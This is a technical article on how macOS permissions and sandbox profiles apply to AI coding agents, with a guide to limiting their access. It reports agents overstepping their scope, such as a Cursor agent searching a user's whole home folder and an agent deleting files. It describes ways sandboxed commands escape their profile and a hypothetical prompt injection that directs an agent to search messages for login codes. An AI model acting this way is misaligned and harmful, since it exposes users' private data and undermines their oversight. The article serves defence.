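Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* gives "system" as the default boundary for reading, and that setting always leaves the SSH folder readable. *Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor's announcement of the feature, makes one exception to broad reading for files that the user has listed in `.cursorignore`, which sandboxed commands can't access. In May 2026, *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper from the security company NCC Group, published the settings from which Cursor had built a profile. They made the whole SSH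 folder readable and allowed about 100 domain patterns, including github.com, gitlab.com and pypi.org.

Documentation is thinner for Apple events and devices. Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple events by default, so `osascript` fails with error -600. The script that gets email subjects from Mail would fail too, even if Terminal already had the Automation permission for Mail. Users can allow Apple events with the `allowAppleEvents` setting, but a project's own settings file can't turn it on. Even with the setting on, TCC checks the terminal's Automation permission before a script controls another app.

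That setting also lets sandboxed commands launch other apps outside the profile without a prompt. The agent could write a shell script and open it in Terminal, as in Johnson's method. The script would then run without the profile and with Terminal's permissions, including Full Disk Access if Terminal has it.

The pages for Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor describe no comparable switch for Apple events, and none of the four companies' sandbox guides includes a rule for the camera or microphone. Google says its default profile denies operations unless a rule allows them, which may block the camera too. In an earlier version of Codex's documentation, OpenAI said the setting `macos_calendar = true` let commands contact the macOS calendar service, and similar settings existed for contacts and Accessibility. Turning one on would have lifted only the profile's restriction, and TCC would still have required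 a permission. By 24 April 2026 these settings were no longer in the *codex-core* documentation.

### Four files under four conditions

Suppose an agent in Terminal runs `cat` on four files: a source file in `~/code`, a private SSH key, a tax document in Documents and the Messages database. In the table, "grant" means Terminal has Full Disk Access, and "no grant" means TCC has no decisions about Terminal. With restricted reading, the profile allows the agent to read only the project and the system files that common tools need.

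| File | No grant, broad reading | Grant, broad reading | No grant, restricted reading | Grant, restricted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project file | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| SSH key | Open | Open | Blocked by profile | Blocked by profile |
| Tax document | Prompt | Open | Blocked by profile | Blocked by profile |
| Messages database | Blocked by TCC | Open | Blocked by both | Blocked by profile |

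Full Disk Access lets these commands read the tax document and the messages only if the Seatbelt profile allows broad reading. The profile alone determines whether they can read the SSH key, because TCC doesn't protect it.

The first row changes if the project is in Documents. Unless Terminal already has access to that folder, the agent's first attempt to read the project triggers a permission prompt for Terminal, even though every profile in the table allows the read.

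The forum thread *Cursor agents should be restricted from access of files outside the project* gives an example of the first column. A user reports asking the Cursor agent to fix compilation errors, with commands set to run automatically only in the sandbox. After looking through the project, the agent began searching the user's whole home folder with `grep`. The user noticed only because macOS began showing prompts for permission to open personal folders.

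The profile worked as written, since it allowed broad reading. Only TCC interrupted the search. If the responsible app had had Full Disk Access, `grep` would have read the same folders without a prompt, and the user might never have found out. This is a single report without a log, but it fits Cursor's documented defaults.

If the Seatbelt profile allows broad reading, Full Disk Access removes the last barrier that macOS puts around most personal files. Encryption and Unix permissions on other accounts' files still apply, and the agent may ask for approval before it runs a command.

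In Claude Code, that approval does not cover every file read by default. The table of tools in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* exempts file reads from approval only inside the working folders, so the agent's file-reading tool needs approval to open the tax document. But Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only shell commands, including `cat`, `grep` and `find`, that run without a prompt in every mode. `cat` can therefore open the same document without approval unless the user turns on a setting that blocks reading outside the working folders.

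A Seatbelt profile that allows broad read access still limits what an agent can do with Full Disk Access. The default profiles allow writing in only a few places, so a sandboxed command could read the user's mail but couldn't delete it from the mail folder.

### What runs outside the profile

These limits apply to shell commands and the processes they start. Much of a coding agent runs elsewhere, and macOS normally still attributes it to the terminal. In Claude Code, the division looks like this:

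| Component | Under the profile | What Claude Code's permission rules check |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command and its child processes | Yes | The command text, before it runs |
| Built-in tools for reading and editing files | No | The file path |
| Local tool server | No | Calls to its tools, but not the server's other activity |
| Hook or helper command | No | Nothing |
| Command that the user exempts | No | The command text |
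| Blocked command that the agent retries | No | The command text, and the retry itself if the user adds a rule for it |

If the developer adds the Documents folder to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths, `cat` can't read the tax document, but Claude Code's own Read tool still can. A deny rule for the Read tool blocks both, because Claude Code also includes such rules when it builds the sandbox profile. According to a University of Vermont guide updated in August 2026, users can't override an administrator's deny rule for the Read tool, but they may be able to reopen a path denied in the sandbox settings, where an allowed path can override a denied one.

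A tool server gives the agent extra functions through MCP. A hook is a command that the agent program runs automatically at a set point, such as after every edit. Both run with the user's full access. Permission rules can stop the model from calling a server's tool, but the server is an ordinary program and can still open files when the model isn't calling it. If Terminal has Full Disk Access, a badly written or malicious server can read the user's messages without any request from the model.

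**Exempted commands.** Developers on a Mac have several reasons to exempt commands from Claude Code's sandbox. Docker doesn't work in it, git can't connect over SSH, and command-line tools written in Go, such as GitHub's `gh`, may fail when they check a server's certificate. Anthropic's suggested fixes include running these commands outside the sandbox. Several of these commands have access to login credentials, so users end up exempting some of the commands with the most access.

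An exemption can also cover more than the user intended. If it includes an interpreter such as `python`, the agent can write a script in the project and run it outside the profile with all the terminal's permissions. But Claude Code checks that every command in a combined line matches an exemption, so adding an exempted command such as `docker` to a line doesn't exempt the rest.

**Retries.** After a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". But an existing rule that allows a command also allows its retry, so a developer who once approved all `curl` commands may see no prompt when Claude Code retries one unsandboxed. The retry also runs without a prompt in the mode that bypasses permissions.

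Codex's permission profiles don't cover tool servers, app connectors, computer use or approved escalations, each of which has its own controls. Codex always requires approval for a tool call that the tool itself labels as destructive, but this doesn't help with a tool that only reads private files or one that is mislabeled.

In Cursor, commands that need full system access run outside the sandbox after the user approves them. Gemini CLI can sandbox its whole process, which should also cover its built-in file tools. Its tool-level mode instead isolates individual actions, such as running a shell command or writing a file.

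Permission rules are also weaker than a profile because they check the text of a command before it runs. A rule against `cat` doesn't match a Python script that opens the same file. A reply in the Cursor thread makes this point about hooks that search commands for forbidden patterns. If the agent runs the script under a profile, the kernel blocks the read whatever the command looks like.

### Telling the two refusals apart

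For protected files, TCC and the agent's Seatbelt profile both produce "Operation not permitted" because the kernel's sandbox extension enforces both. TCC only decides whether to allow access, and the extension carries out that decision.

In Claude Code, even a blocked network connection can produce this error. This can happen, for example, when a database client tries to connect without using the sandbox's proxy, a local program through which sandboxed commands reach the internet.

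Users who confuse a Seatbelt denial with a TCC denial can remove the wrong protection. Google advises users who see "Operation not permitted" to try a more permissive profile or make more folders available. If TCC caused the error, this doesn't help, and it leaves the agent with fewer limits. The opposite mistake is to give Terminal Full Disk Access when a profile blocked the command. The command still fails, and every other program run in Terminal gains access to the user's mail.

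If TCC blocks a read, an agent may assume that its sandbox blocked it and ask to run the command outside the sandbox. The retry will fail too, because Terminal is still the responsible process.

A quick check is to run the same command in an ordinary tab of the same terminal app, where it has the terminal's permissions but not the profile. If the command now works without a prompt, the profile was blocking it. If it fails with the same error, the cause is probably TCC.

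The system log gives a more direct answer. When macOS refused Insent access to Documents in Oakley's test, TCC first logged a result with `authValue=0`, the code for a denial. The sandbox then logged an entry that named the Documents service and contained the words "denied by TCC for Insent". A developer can search the last five minutes of the log for that wording:

`log show --last 5m --predicate 'eventMessage CONTAINS "denied by TCC"'`

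A denial by the agent's own profile doesn't involve TCC, so it should not produce this wording. In Codex, `codex sandbox macos --log-denials` runs a given command in the sandbox and reports what the profile blocks.

Claude Code labels its denials. In the profile that Plaskett published, the deny rules carry a log message that starts with `CMD64_` and ends with `_SBX`. The text between them encodes part of the command that Claude Code was running.

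In Plaskett's example, the label decodes to exactly 100 characters, all from the setup code that Claude Code puts before a command, so it doesn't include the command itself, `ls -al`. The label still shows that the denial came from Claude Code's profile, and searching the log for `_SBX` should find it.

### Whether network limits make broad reading safe

Compilers and package managers need files from many places outside a project, which is a practical reason to allow broad read access. Its defenders can also argue that reading does little harm if the data can't leave the Mac. Anthropic says a sandbox needs both network and file limits because, without network limits, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

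The argument is strongest for Codex, which blocks commands from using the network by default. It fails for Gemini CLI's default profile, which lets a command read a private key and upload it immediately.

Cursor and Claude Code fall in between. Several domains on the list in Plaskett's example accept uploads, including github.com and gitlab.com. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data out. Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that a program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a program may be able to disguise its destination. Claude Code's web-fetching tool runs outside the sandbox and doesn't follow the list of allowed domains, though it has its own permission rules.

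A sandboxed command can also leak data without network access. It can copy text from a private document into a project file, such as a test example or a debugging log. If the developer doesn't notice and publishes the project, the private text is published too.

Network limits on commands also don't keep data from the model provider. When an agent runs `grep` across the home folder, the matching lines return to the agent process, which sends them to the model as part of the conversation. The agent process needs that connection to work, and it runs outside the profile that limits its commands. In the Cursor user's case, any personal text that matched the search would normally have gone to the model, even with `grep` blocked from the network.

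Sending a tax document to a model provider is less harmful than sending it to a thief, but the developer may have promised a client not to share such files with other companies, and the provider's rules now determine how long it keeps the text. Companies can also use Codex's optional monitoring to track their developers' agents, and its records of tool results include a snippet of the output. If a search has picked up a private message, part of it could end up in an employer's logs.

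## Does a grant to the terminal amount to consent for the agent?

When a coding agent reads a user's mail through Terminal's Full Disk Access, macOS is working as designed, because the user turned the permission on and it covers the request. That doesn't mean the user agreed to let an agent read the mail. TCC's records can't show whether they did, because the stored row lists only Terminal and TCC can't distinguish the agent from the user.

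### The case for consent

The argument that the user did agree has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The user approved Full Disk Access for Terminal.
2. Terminal exists to run other programs, so approving Terminal means approving whatever runs in it.
3. The user started the agent in Terminal.
4. The user therefore consented to the agent's use of Full Disk Access.

This argument applies well to some users. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) lists Terminal among the apps that have Full Disk Access on Heer's Mac, to avoid a stream of permission requests. A user like this who installs an agent, knowing that programs in Terminal share its permissions, can hardly complain that macOS gave the agent access without their consent.

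Other cases need a test of what counts as consent. Apple supplied one in October 2026, when it criticised developers for exposing data "without users' full knowledge and understanding". By that test, turning on a switch in System Settings is good evidence of consent only if the user knew what it would allow.

### A grant older than the agent

A developer who once gave Terminal Full Disk Access for a backup script did grant the access that a coding agent later inherits. But the developer agreed to let a script copy files to a disk they owned, not to let an agent send much of what it reads to a model provider.

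A defender of the argument can reply that the developer renewed the permission by leaving it on when they could have switched it off at any time, but this is convincing only if the developer remembers the setting. While Full Disk Access is on, macOS never shows the folder prompts that might remind them.

The developer may not have understood the permission when granting it. The Eclectic Light Company wrote in April 2026 that many people misunderstand the protected folders and so give apps Full Disk Access unnecessarily.

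The macOS 27.3 beta includes reminders of which apps have Full Disk Access. Viticci describes a list of these apps in the menu bar, and Tsai found that the Files & Folders settings permanently show an exclamation mark and a red stop sign next to them. If both reminders also cover permissions granted before the update, a developer who sees Terminal there and starts an agent anyway has made something close to a fresh decision about that access.

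### Commands that don't exist yet

The second premise holds better for tools like `grep` than for agents, because an agent's user sets only the goal and leaves the choice of commands to the model.

Developers have always run programs without reading them first, and an installation script can also open files that its user never thought about. But anyone can inspect the script's commands before running it, and it will do much the same thing on another Mac. An agent generates its commands after the user presses Return, so nobody can inspect them before starting it.

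The Cursor user who asked for help with compilation errors didn't expect a search of the whole home folder. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions a post by Summer Yue of Meta about a worse outcome, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac. She had presumably started the agent willingly, but few people would say she had consented to the deletion.

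Even the companies that build the models can't reliably foresee what an agent will do. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists several cases from that year. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Anthropic's Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests, through an unintended internet connection. Both companies said the evaluations ran without some of the safeguards in their products, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a coding agent on a Mac would misbehave. But they show that a person can start an agent without choosing what it does.

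The best reply is that many coding agents ask before they act. A user who reads and approves a command has agreed to it, whatever the terminal's permissions are. But agents don't ask about everything. Claude Code, for instance, runs `cat` and `grep` without a prompt by default. And Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively.

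Meta addresses this in Muse with a separate component called Sentinel, which allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user. According to Meta, users can set separate permissions for reading and writing and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. Terminal's Full Disk Access has none of these limits. A permission that had them would match what a user has in mind when asking an agent for help.

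### Text that redirects the agent

Prompt injection weakens the third premise. In a prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it and take it for an instruction. Suppose a downloaded package contains a note telling agents to search the user's messages for login codes and put them in a bug report. The developer asks the agent to install the package, and the agent reads the note and runs the search with Terminal's permissions.

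The developer started the agent, but the idea of searching the messages came from a stranger. Even if the developer accepted this risk by using an agent, that doesn't mean they consented to the search, just as people who leave the house for the day accept a risk of burglary without consenting to one.

When Anthropic launched its browser agent in August 2025, it published figures on how often such attacks work. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* (2026), a blog post hostile to the company, quotes success rates of 23.6% before Anthropic added any defences and 11.2% afterwards. These figures are more than a year old and concern a browser agent, so they don't measure how often attacks on current coding agents succeed. They do show that Anthropic knew of the problem and had only partly solved it when it released the agent.

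TCC can't distinguish an injected request from a genuine one, since both come from a program in Terminal.

### The people at the other end

Even a user who fully understands the grant can consent only for themselves. A message history contains other people's words, and most of those people don't know that the recipient uses an agent. Apple said in its October statement that Full Disk Access can compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with.

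*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on internal complaints by Meta staff about Muse. The complaints described the agent reading chats in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. As with iMessages, encryption in transit doesn't protect the text from software on the recipient's computer.

People who send messages do accept some of this exposure. A recipient can show a message to a friend or forward it, and no operating system prevents that. Heer adds that Apple's defaults also expose correspondents. Unless a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, iCloud device backups include the Messages history in a form that Apple can decrypt. A user who turns it on still depends on their correspondents to do the same.

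This makes Apple's concern look selective, but the user's consent still doesn't cover anyone else. An agent can also read ten years of conversations in one search, far more than a friend sees by glancing at one message.

### What the Muse dispute shows about users' understanding

In September 2026, Jason Aten complained that Muse had read his private messages. His complaint is a useful test of a simpler situation, in which the user approves the agent itself by name. Muse is a desktop app with its own entry in the Full Disk Access list, so it doesn't inherit this permission from a terminal.

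Meta's denial came from Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, in a TechCrunch report that Reece quotes. According to Heer, Muse can read the messages only under two conditions:

- The user has given Muse Full Disk Access in System Settings.
- Muse's own Messages Connector is on.

Aten's account conflicts with this on the second point. He says he explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. He is less clear on the first point. A follow-up article suggests he turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. Heer, who found the description confusing, notes that this would point to a possible security flaw in macOS.

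Jeff Johnson, the Mac developer who described the shell-script route into Terminal, tried to reconstruct what had happened, and Tsai (2026) quotes the result in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*. Johnson installed Muse in a virtual machine, a simulated Mac running on a real one, and recorded the screen during its first launch. Muse opened the Full Disk Access pane in System Settings, but the user had to turn the permission on, because macOS doesn't let apps do that themselves.

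Johnson concluded from this that if Muse uploaded the Messages database, Aten must have given it Full Disk Access at some point. Otherwise Muse would have had to exploit an unknown vulnerability in macOS. Reece's two small tests with another app support this conclusion.

Johnson is probably right, although the recording shows what a new user sees, not what Aten clicked. Aten's report that Muse could read messages after he had switched the permission off also has ordinary explanations. Muse could have kept its access until he quit and reopened it, or it could have already uploaded the database and continued answering questions from the copy. Nobody has published evidence confirming either explanation.

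Johnson says bluntly that Aten refuses to admit granting Full Disk Access. Tsai, more charitably, says Muse asked Aten to turn it on, and Aten either doesn't remember doing so or didn't understand what it meant. In November, Heer (2026) reported in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* that Aten had still not acknowledged turning it on.

If Tsai is right, a professional technology writer went through the whole procedure for one named app and still believed he had refused it access to his messages. The two separate controls may have contributed to the misunderstanding. A user who has declined the connector could reasonably think the messages are off limits, and not connect them with a permission whose name mentions only a disk.

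In *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, Gruber (2026) takes a broader view and thinks many people click OK on everything because they expect a Mac to limit apps as an iPhone does. On an iPhone, an app like Muse can't read a user's email or iMessages even if the user agrees to every request, because Apple offers no permission for that. Gruber's explanation is plausible, but he has no figures for it and asked Apple's retail staff to write in if they were seeing related complaints.

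Terminal users are more technical on average, so they are more likely to know what Full Disk Access does. In other ways, though, their grant is harder to call consent than Aten's. Aten's settings listed Muse by name, while a developer's settings list only Terminal. Muse also had its own connector, which served as a second switch. A coding agent can run `sqlite3` on the Messages database without a connector.

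### From the October statement to the 27.3 beta

Apple responded on October 2, 2026, with a short notice to developers. It described Full Disk Access as a way around the usual privacy controls that exists so that backup apps can work, and said some developers use it in ways that put users at risk. Apple didn't name Muse or any other product, but it warned that the risks of this level of access "will grow substantially" as AI agents become "increasingly capable and autonomous". It promised that users would in future be able to grant the permission only through "very explicit user action".

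The notice gave no date and didn't explain how the new controls would work. Details came on November 16 with the second beta of macOS 27.3. Apple describes the new procedure on a support page, and Tsai fills in how it works in practice. For an app that gets the new choice, it looks like this:

1. In the Full Disk Access settings, the user clicks the plus button and finds the app on the disk. Earlier versions usually listed an app that had tried to open protected folders, so the user only had to turn on its switch. Dragging the app into the list no longer works either.
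2. A dialog offers a choice between specific folders and the whole disk. The default button is Choose Folders, and the other is Bypass System Protections.
3. If the user clicks the second button, macOS lists three things that the app will be able to do: read, change, delete and export all data; view hidden and recently deleted photos; and browse websites as the user. The user has to click a separate red OK button for each.
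4. Only then can the user click Turn On Full Disk Access.
5. The user enters a password and clicks Modify Settings.

Heer compares the three OK buttons to initialling each paragraph of a legal document. The warning about websites mentions bank and medical accounts. Makers of disk backup software can ask Apple for an entitlement that lets their apps keep the earlier, simpler procedure.

The third beta of macOS 27.3 added Private Folders, which lets apps request particular folders and tells users how many emails an app could access. Levytam (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* that the prompts also count messages. macOS 27.3 was still in beta as of Levytam's December 6, 2026 report, so most Mac users still have the older settings, and Apple may change the design again before release.

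These screens address the misunderstanding that Tsai suspects in Aten's case. It would be hard to click through three red warnings, type a password and later believe that the app had no access to anything private. A user also learns more from a count of 40,000 emails than from the words "Full Disk Access".

### More control, or only more warnings

Before the details came out, Tsai argued that a scarier warning wouldn't solve the user's problem. People who install an agent like Muse probably want it to find things in their mail or messages. If they can only share everything or nothing, a warning may deter them but won't let them share less. Tsai's own spam filter, SpamSieve, has the same problem because it needs the user's mail but not the messages or browsing history that come with the permission.

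Letting users choose folders addresses part of this complaint. But when the second beta appeared, Tsai pointed out that apps still couldn't tell macOS which folders they needed or find out which ones the user had chosen. Each app had to explain the steps itself and send the user to System Settings. Private Folders, which came later, seems to let apps tell macOS which folders they need, but it is less clear whether they can also check which ones the user chose.

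Tsai's other request, a read-only option, remains open. He would be more comfortable sharing data with an app that couldn't damage it, and as a developer he doesn't want to ask for more access than his apps need. Adam Engst of the Mac publication TidBITS has the same problem with SetShot, an app that shows which system settings a user has changed. As podfeet (2026) notes in *CCATP #844*, SetShot only has to read files, but Engst must ask for permission to write as well.

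A read-only permission would do more to protect data from an agent's mistakes than to protect privacy. Tsai is relaxed about reading partly because he blocks most of his apps from the network, but a coding agent that uses a remote model needs a connection.

Nick Heer objects on grounds of fairness. Apple's assistant Siri can use much of the same data, but its users never see the red buttons. According to Heer, people who don't want Siri or Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, to use an app's data in macOS 27 have to exclude that app. He doesn't believe Apple made the change to protect Siri, but he worries that a competing agent will struggle against one that has full access from the start, and that owners of large platforms can use privacy arguments to limit competition.

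Viticci, who otherwise likes the new design, has some sympathy for this point, since Siri has comparable access and doesn't even appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer attributes this to Apple trusting itself and to users having accepted its licence and privacy policy. Their consent is loose in the same way as a developer's grant to Terminal, because the user accepts a whole product once and that acceptance then covers abilities the product gains later.

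John Gruber first worried that Apple would take a necessary tool away from expert users. After the second beta, he thought the changes gave users more control over their Macs, as quoted by Tsai. Viticci agrees. Experts can still click through the warnings and give Codex or Claude access to the whole disk, while everyone else gets a simple way to grant less access. Viticci expects that this could help agents spread, because people who distrust Meta or OpenAI could limit their apps to a few folders. That depends on those companies making their apps work with partial access.

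Heer had not considered that possibility, but still thinks that some kinds of information will require Full Disk Access. Heer also worries that the warnings will become less effective if ordinary utilities trigger them too. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, doubts that users will understand the consequences of the different combinations. Grant would rather have each app determine what access it needs and present that to the user in plain terms.

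Gruber and Viticci are right about ordinary desktop apps. Muse's users can now choose which folders to share with it, and the settings identify Muse by name. The doubts about warnings apply mainly to people who have decided to share everything anyway.

### What changes for a terminal

The update changes very little for a terminal that already has Full Disk Access. Earlier permissions stay in effect, so the developer with the old backup script will see none of the new warnings when starting an agent in Terminal.

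As with System and App Protection Override, the developer can narrow the access only by removing Terminal from the list and adding it again. Apple says the choice of folders appears for some apps but doesn't say whether Terminal is one of them.

The developer could give Terminal access to only the Documents folder. An agent in Terminal would then lose access to mail and messages, which is an improvement. But the restriction applies to the whole app, so the developer's own shell would also lose access to the mail folder, and an old script that copied it would fail. If the developer later restored that access for the script, the agent would regain it too.

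Apple's advice on choosing folders also doesn't suit a terminal. Apple tells users to check the app's setup instructions, or to contact the developer if they aren't sure. A spam filter's developer can say which folders the app needs, but a terminal's developer can't, because the answer depends on what the user runs in it.

Private Folders may have the same problem, because the request has to come from an app that knows what it needs, and old tools such as `grep` just try to open files. If a terminal's maker added a request for the mail folder, the prompt would presumably show the number of emails but name only the terminal, as the terminal's other prompts do.

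For new permissions, the three confirmations strengthen the first premise of the consent argument, because a developer who gives Terminal Full Disk Access under macOS 27.3 will know what Terminal can reach. But the confirmations don't mention the programs that run inside Terminal, so they don't strengthen the second premise.

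## Ways to give an agent less access than the terminal has

TCC can't distinguish an agent from the terminal it runs in, so to give the agent less access, a developer has to change the terminal's permissions, start the agent differently or add a barrier that doesn't depend on TCC. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 public reports of file misuse across 13 agent frameworks, describes the usual trade-off between unrestricted access, which risks harm, and frequent prompts, which burden users and block agents. A setup that removes access without adding prompts is worth some effort.

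| Arrangement | What it removes | What stays readable | Cost in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access off for the terminal | Mail, messages, Safari data, backups | Unprotected files and folders with their own grants | Scripts that need the permission fail |
| Second terminal app with no grants | All the TCC access of the usual terminal | Unprotected files, including credentials | The developer must use the right window |
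| Chosen folders in macOS 27.3 | Protected data outside those folders | The chosen folders and unprotected files | The limit also applies to the developer's own commands |
| Read restrictions in the agent's settings | Any path the developer lists | Everything else the terminal can read | Some build tools fail until the developer allows their folders |
| Agent as its own responsible process | All the TCC access of the terminal | Unprotected files, including credentials | A special launcher, and new prompts after some updates |
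| Separate user account | The developer's private files, including keys | The shared project and files open to every account | A second set of tools, settings and logins |
| Managed privacy settings | Whatever the company denies | Unprotected files | Developers can't make exceptions |

### Reducing the terminal's own permissions

The simplest change is for the developer to switch Terminal off in the Full Disk Access list, then quit and reopen the app. The old backup script would then fail, but nobody uses it. If a script still needs the permission, the developer can turn it on for that job and off afterwards. The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving it on longer than necessary.

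Terminal may still have narrower permissions, such as access to Documents or control of Mail, so the developer should switch those off too. Switching an entry off under Files & Folders is safer than removing it, because a removed app can prompt again and someone in a hurry may click Allow.

macOS 27.3 may let the developer limit Terminal to specific folders, if Apple offers that choice for terminals. Apple says the developer can change the selection later with the Info button next to the app under Files & Folders. This helps if the developer's own scripts need one protected folder, but the agent gets access to that folder too.

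### A second terminal or a separate identity

The developer can keep Terminal's permissions for personal use and run agents in a second terminal app that has none. A renamed copy of Terminal won't work, because TCC generally tracks apps by bundle identifier, as Objective-See notes, and renaming doesn't change it. Tsai saw a related problem on a test Mac with several copies of one app, which were listed separately under Files & Folders, but removing one removed the others. iTerm2 has its own identifier, and in Qt's experiment macOS treated iTerm2 as the app responsible for programs started there.

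The main risk is starting the agent in the wrong window, where it gets Terminal's permissions without warning. Giving the agent's terminal a different background colour makes the windows easier to tell apart. A third-party terminal also lacks Terminal's exemption from the local network permission, so an agent that tests an app on a nearby phone may trigger a prompt.

If Terminal keeps Full Disk Access, an unsandboxed agent in iTerm2 could still use that access by opening a shell script in Terminal.

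Disclaiming the agent should have the same effect on TCC without a second terminal. The developer can start the agent through a launcher such as Vestbø's `disclaim` command, perhaps with a shell alias to do this every time. But disclaiming relies on a function that Apple doesn't document. If the agent is a bare executable, it may also lose its permissions after an update or, like drewolbrich's agent in Xcode, never appear in System Settings. For most people a second terminal is the better choice, because it is a signed app whose identifier stays the same across updates.

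### Read restrictions in the agent's settings

None of these changes protects an SSH key, because TCC doesn't check which programs read it. A Seatbelt profile can stop the agent from reading the key. Approval prompts alone are weaker, and Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

A developer can block specific sensitive paths, or block the whole home folder and allow only what the agent needs. In Claude Code, the rule with the narrower path wins, so a project inside a blocked home folder can stay readable. The setting `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` does much the same without a list of paths. Blocking the home folder covers files the developer forgot about, but many package caches and language tools are there, so builds may fail at first.

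Exceptions can undo much of a sandbox's protection. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* suggests settings that block access to the home folder and stop Claude Code from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox. But the settings exempt all `git` commands from the sandbox and let sandboxed commands use every Unix socket, a channel that programs on the same Mac use to communicate. Git can run other programs through aliases, and those programs then run outside the sandbox too. `ssh-agent` lets programs use its unlocked keys through a Unix socket, so sandboxed commands can use them. Claude Code still asks before running most `git` commands that change something, unless the developer has approved them in advance.

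Developers often keep access tokens in environment variables rather than files, and programs inherit these variables from the shell. Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting can remove named variables, such as `GITHUB_TOKEN`, before each sandboxed command runs.

### A separate user account

Unix permissions offer little protection between programs in the same account, but they work well if the agent has its own account. The developer creates a standard account, installs the agent there and either logs in to it or starts the agent with `sudo -u`. The agent then can't open the developer's Documents folder, mail or private SSH keys, even if Terminal has Full Disk Access, because TCC can't override Unix permissions. The same limits apply to hooks and tool servers, which run outside Claude Code's sandbox. This works only if the new account has no administrator rights, because root access would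 bypass the permissions.

Sharing the project takes more work, because the agent's account needs permission to use the project folder and to pass through the folders above it, and the developer needs access to files the agent creates. Access control lists, which `chmod +a` can add, can grant both. They can also give the agent read-only access to a folder, which TCC can't do.

Both accounts may still have access to some files. macOS keeps Documents and Library private, but other accounts can usually read a folder the developer creates at the top of the home folder, such as `~/code`. The developer can check the permissions with `ls -l`. Many external drives ignore file ownership, so Terminal's TCC permissions may still matter there.

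The agent also needs its own git settings, tools and logins. Setting these up is a nuisance, but it lets the developer give the agent weaker credentials. A virtual machine can separate the agent from the developer's files more completely, but it needs its own operating system and tools, and the agent can still access any shared folder.

### Managed privacy settings

A company can set some TCC decisions through a configuration profile that its device management service installs. Each entry identifies an app by bundle identifier or a program by path, and includes a code-signing requirement and a choice to allow or deny access. If profiles conflict, macOS uses the more restrictive setting.

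A company could deny Full Disk Access to Terminal this way, and developers couldn't grant it themselves. Denying access to the agent's executable would probably achieve little, because TCC checks the terminal's permissions.

Profiles can deny access to the camera and microphone but can't grant it. In macOS 27 they can no longer grant Accessibility either, as Quinn confirms in the thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*. Apple's replacement is a new app setting that asks the user to approve the company's defaults. A developer in the thread couldn't get it to work and reported that support staff at Jamf, a device management software company, had called the setting's type invalid.

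Companies can also control which programs run. Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates* describes lists of allowed and denied programs for macOS 27. The lists identify a program by its developer's team or a hash of its code. A company could use them to block an unapproved agent, but they don't limit what an approved agent can read.

### One setup from start to finish

The following setup runs Claude Code in iTerm2, keeps the project outside the protected folders and restricts read access to credentials. It assumes that the developer no longer needs Full Disk Access in Terminal.

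1. Switch off Terminal's Full Disk Access, then quit and reopen Terminal.
2. Install iTerm2 and open it from the Applications folder. If it was already on the Mac, run `tccutil reset All com.googlecode.iterm2` to erase its earlier permissions.
3. Put the project in `~/code/shop`.
4. Add the settings below to `~/.claude/settings.json`, keeping any settings already there.
5. In iTerm2, type `cd ~/code/shop` and start the agent.

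```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.zsh_history)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The `Read` rules cover both the agent's file-reading tool and its sandboxed commands. `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, instead of running commands without it. The last setting stops Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox.

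The developer can avoid giving iTerm2 extra access by not dragging files from protected folders into it. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026), a report by security researchers, notes that macOS has no supported way to revoke this access.

A developer whose project isn't in Documents can click Don't Allow when macOS asks whether iTerm2 may open that folder. A reply in *Cursor now scans my entire hard drive (MacOS)* gives Cursor users similar advice and also recommends opening only the project folder, because opening a broad folder such as `~/dev` lets the agent's searches extend beyond the project.

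Sandboxed commands can't use the SSH keys, so the developer pushes code from Terminal and can review the changes first. The rules leave the project's `.env` file readable because the tests may need it. The file should contain only test credentials that don't give access to customer data.

The agent now has no direct access to Apple's Mail, Messages or Safari data, or to Time Machine backups. macOS 27 also protects other apps' containers. In *Accessing preferences in another app's sandbox*, a developer reports that Terminal couldn't change a screensaver's settings there, even with `sudo`. Several kinds of personal data remain exposed:

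- other projects in `~/code`, including their `.env` files
- loose files in Pictures, Movies and Music, where The Eclectic Light Company found no general folder protection
- credentials missing from the rules, such as those in `~/.npmrc` or `~/.kube`
- data from apps that Apple hasn't protected, such as Thunderbird's mail
- files on some external drives that macOS mounts during startup

Blocking the whole home folder would close most of these gaps for shell commands. Hooks and local tool servers could still read the files, including the SSH keys. To restrict hooks and tool servers too, Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime.

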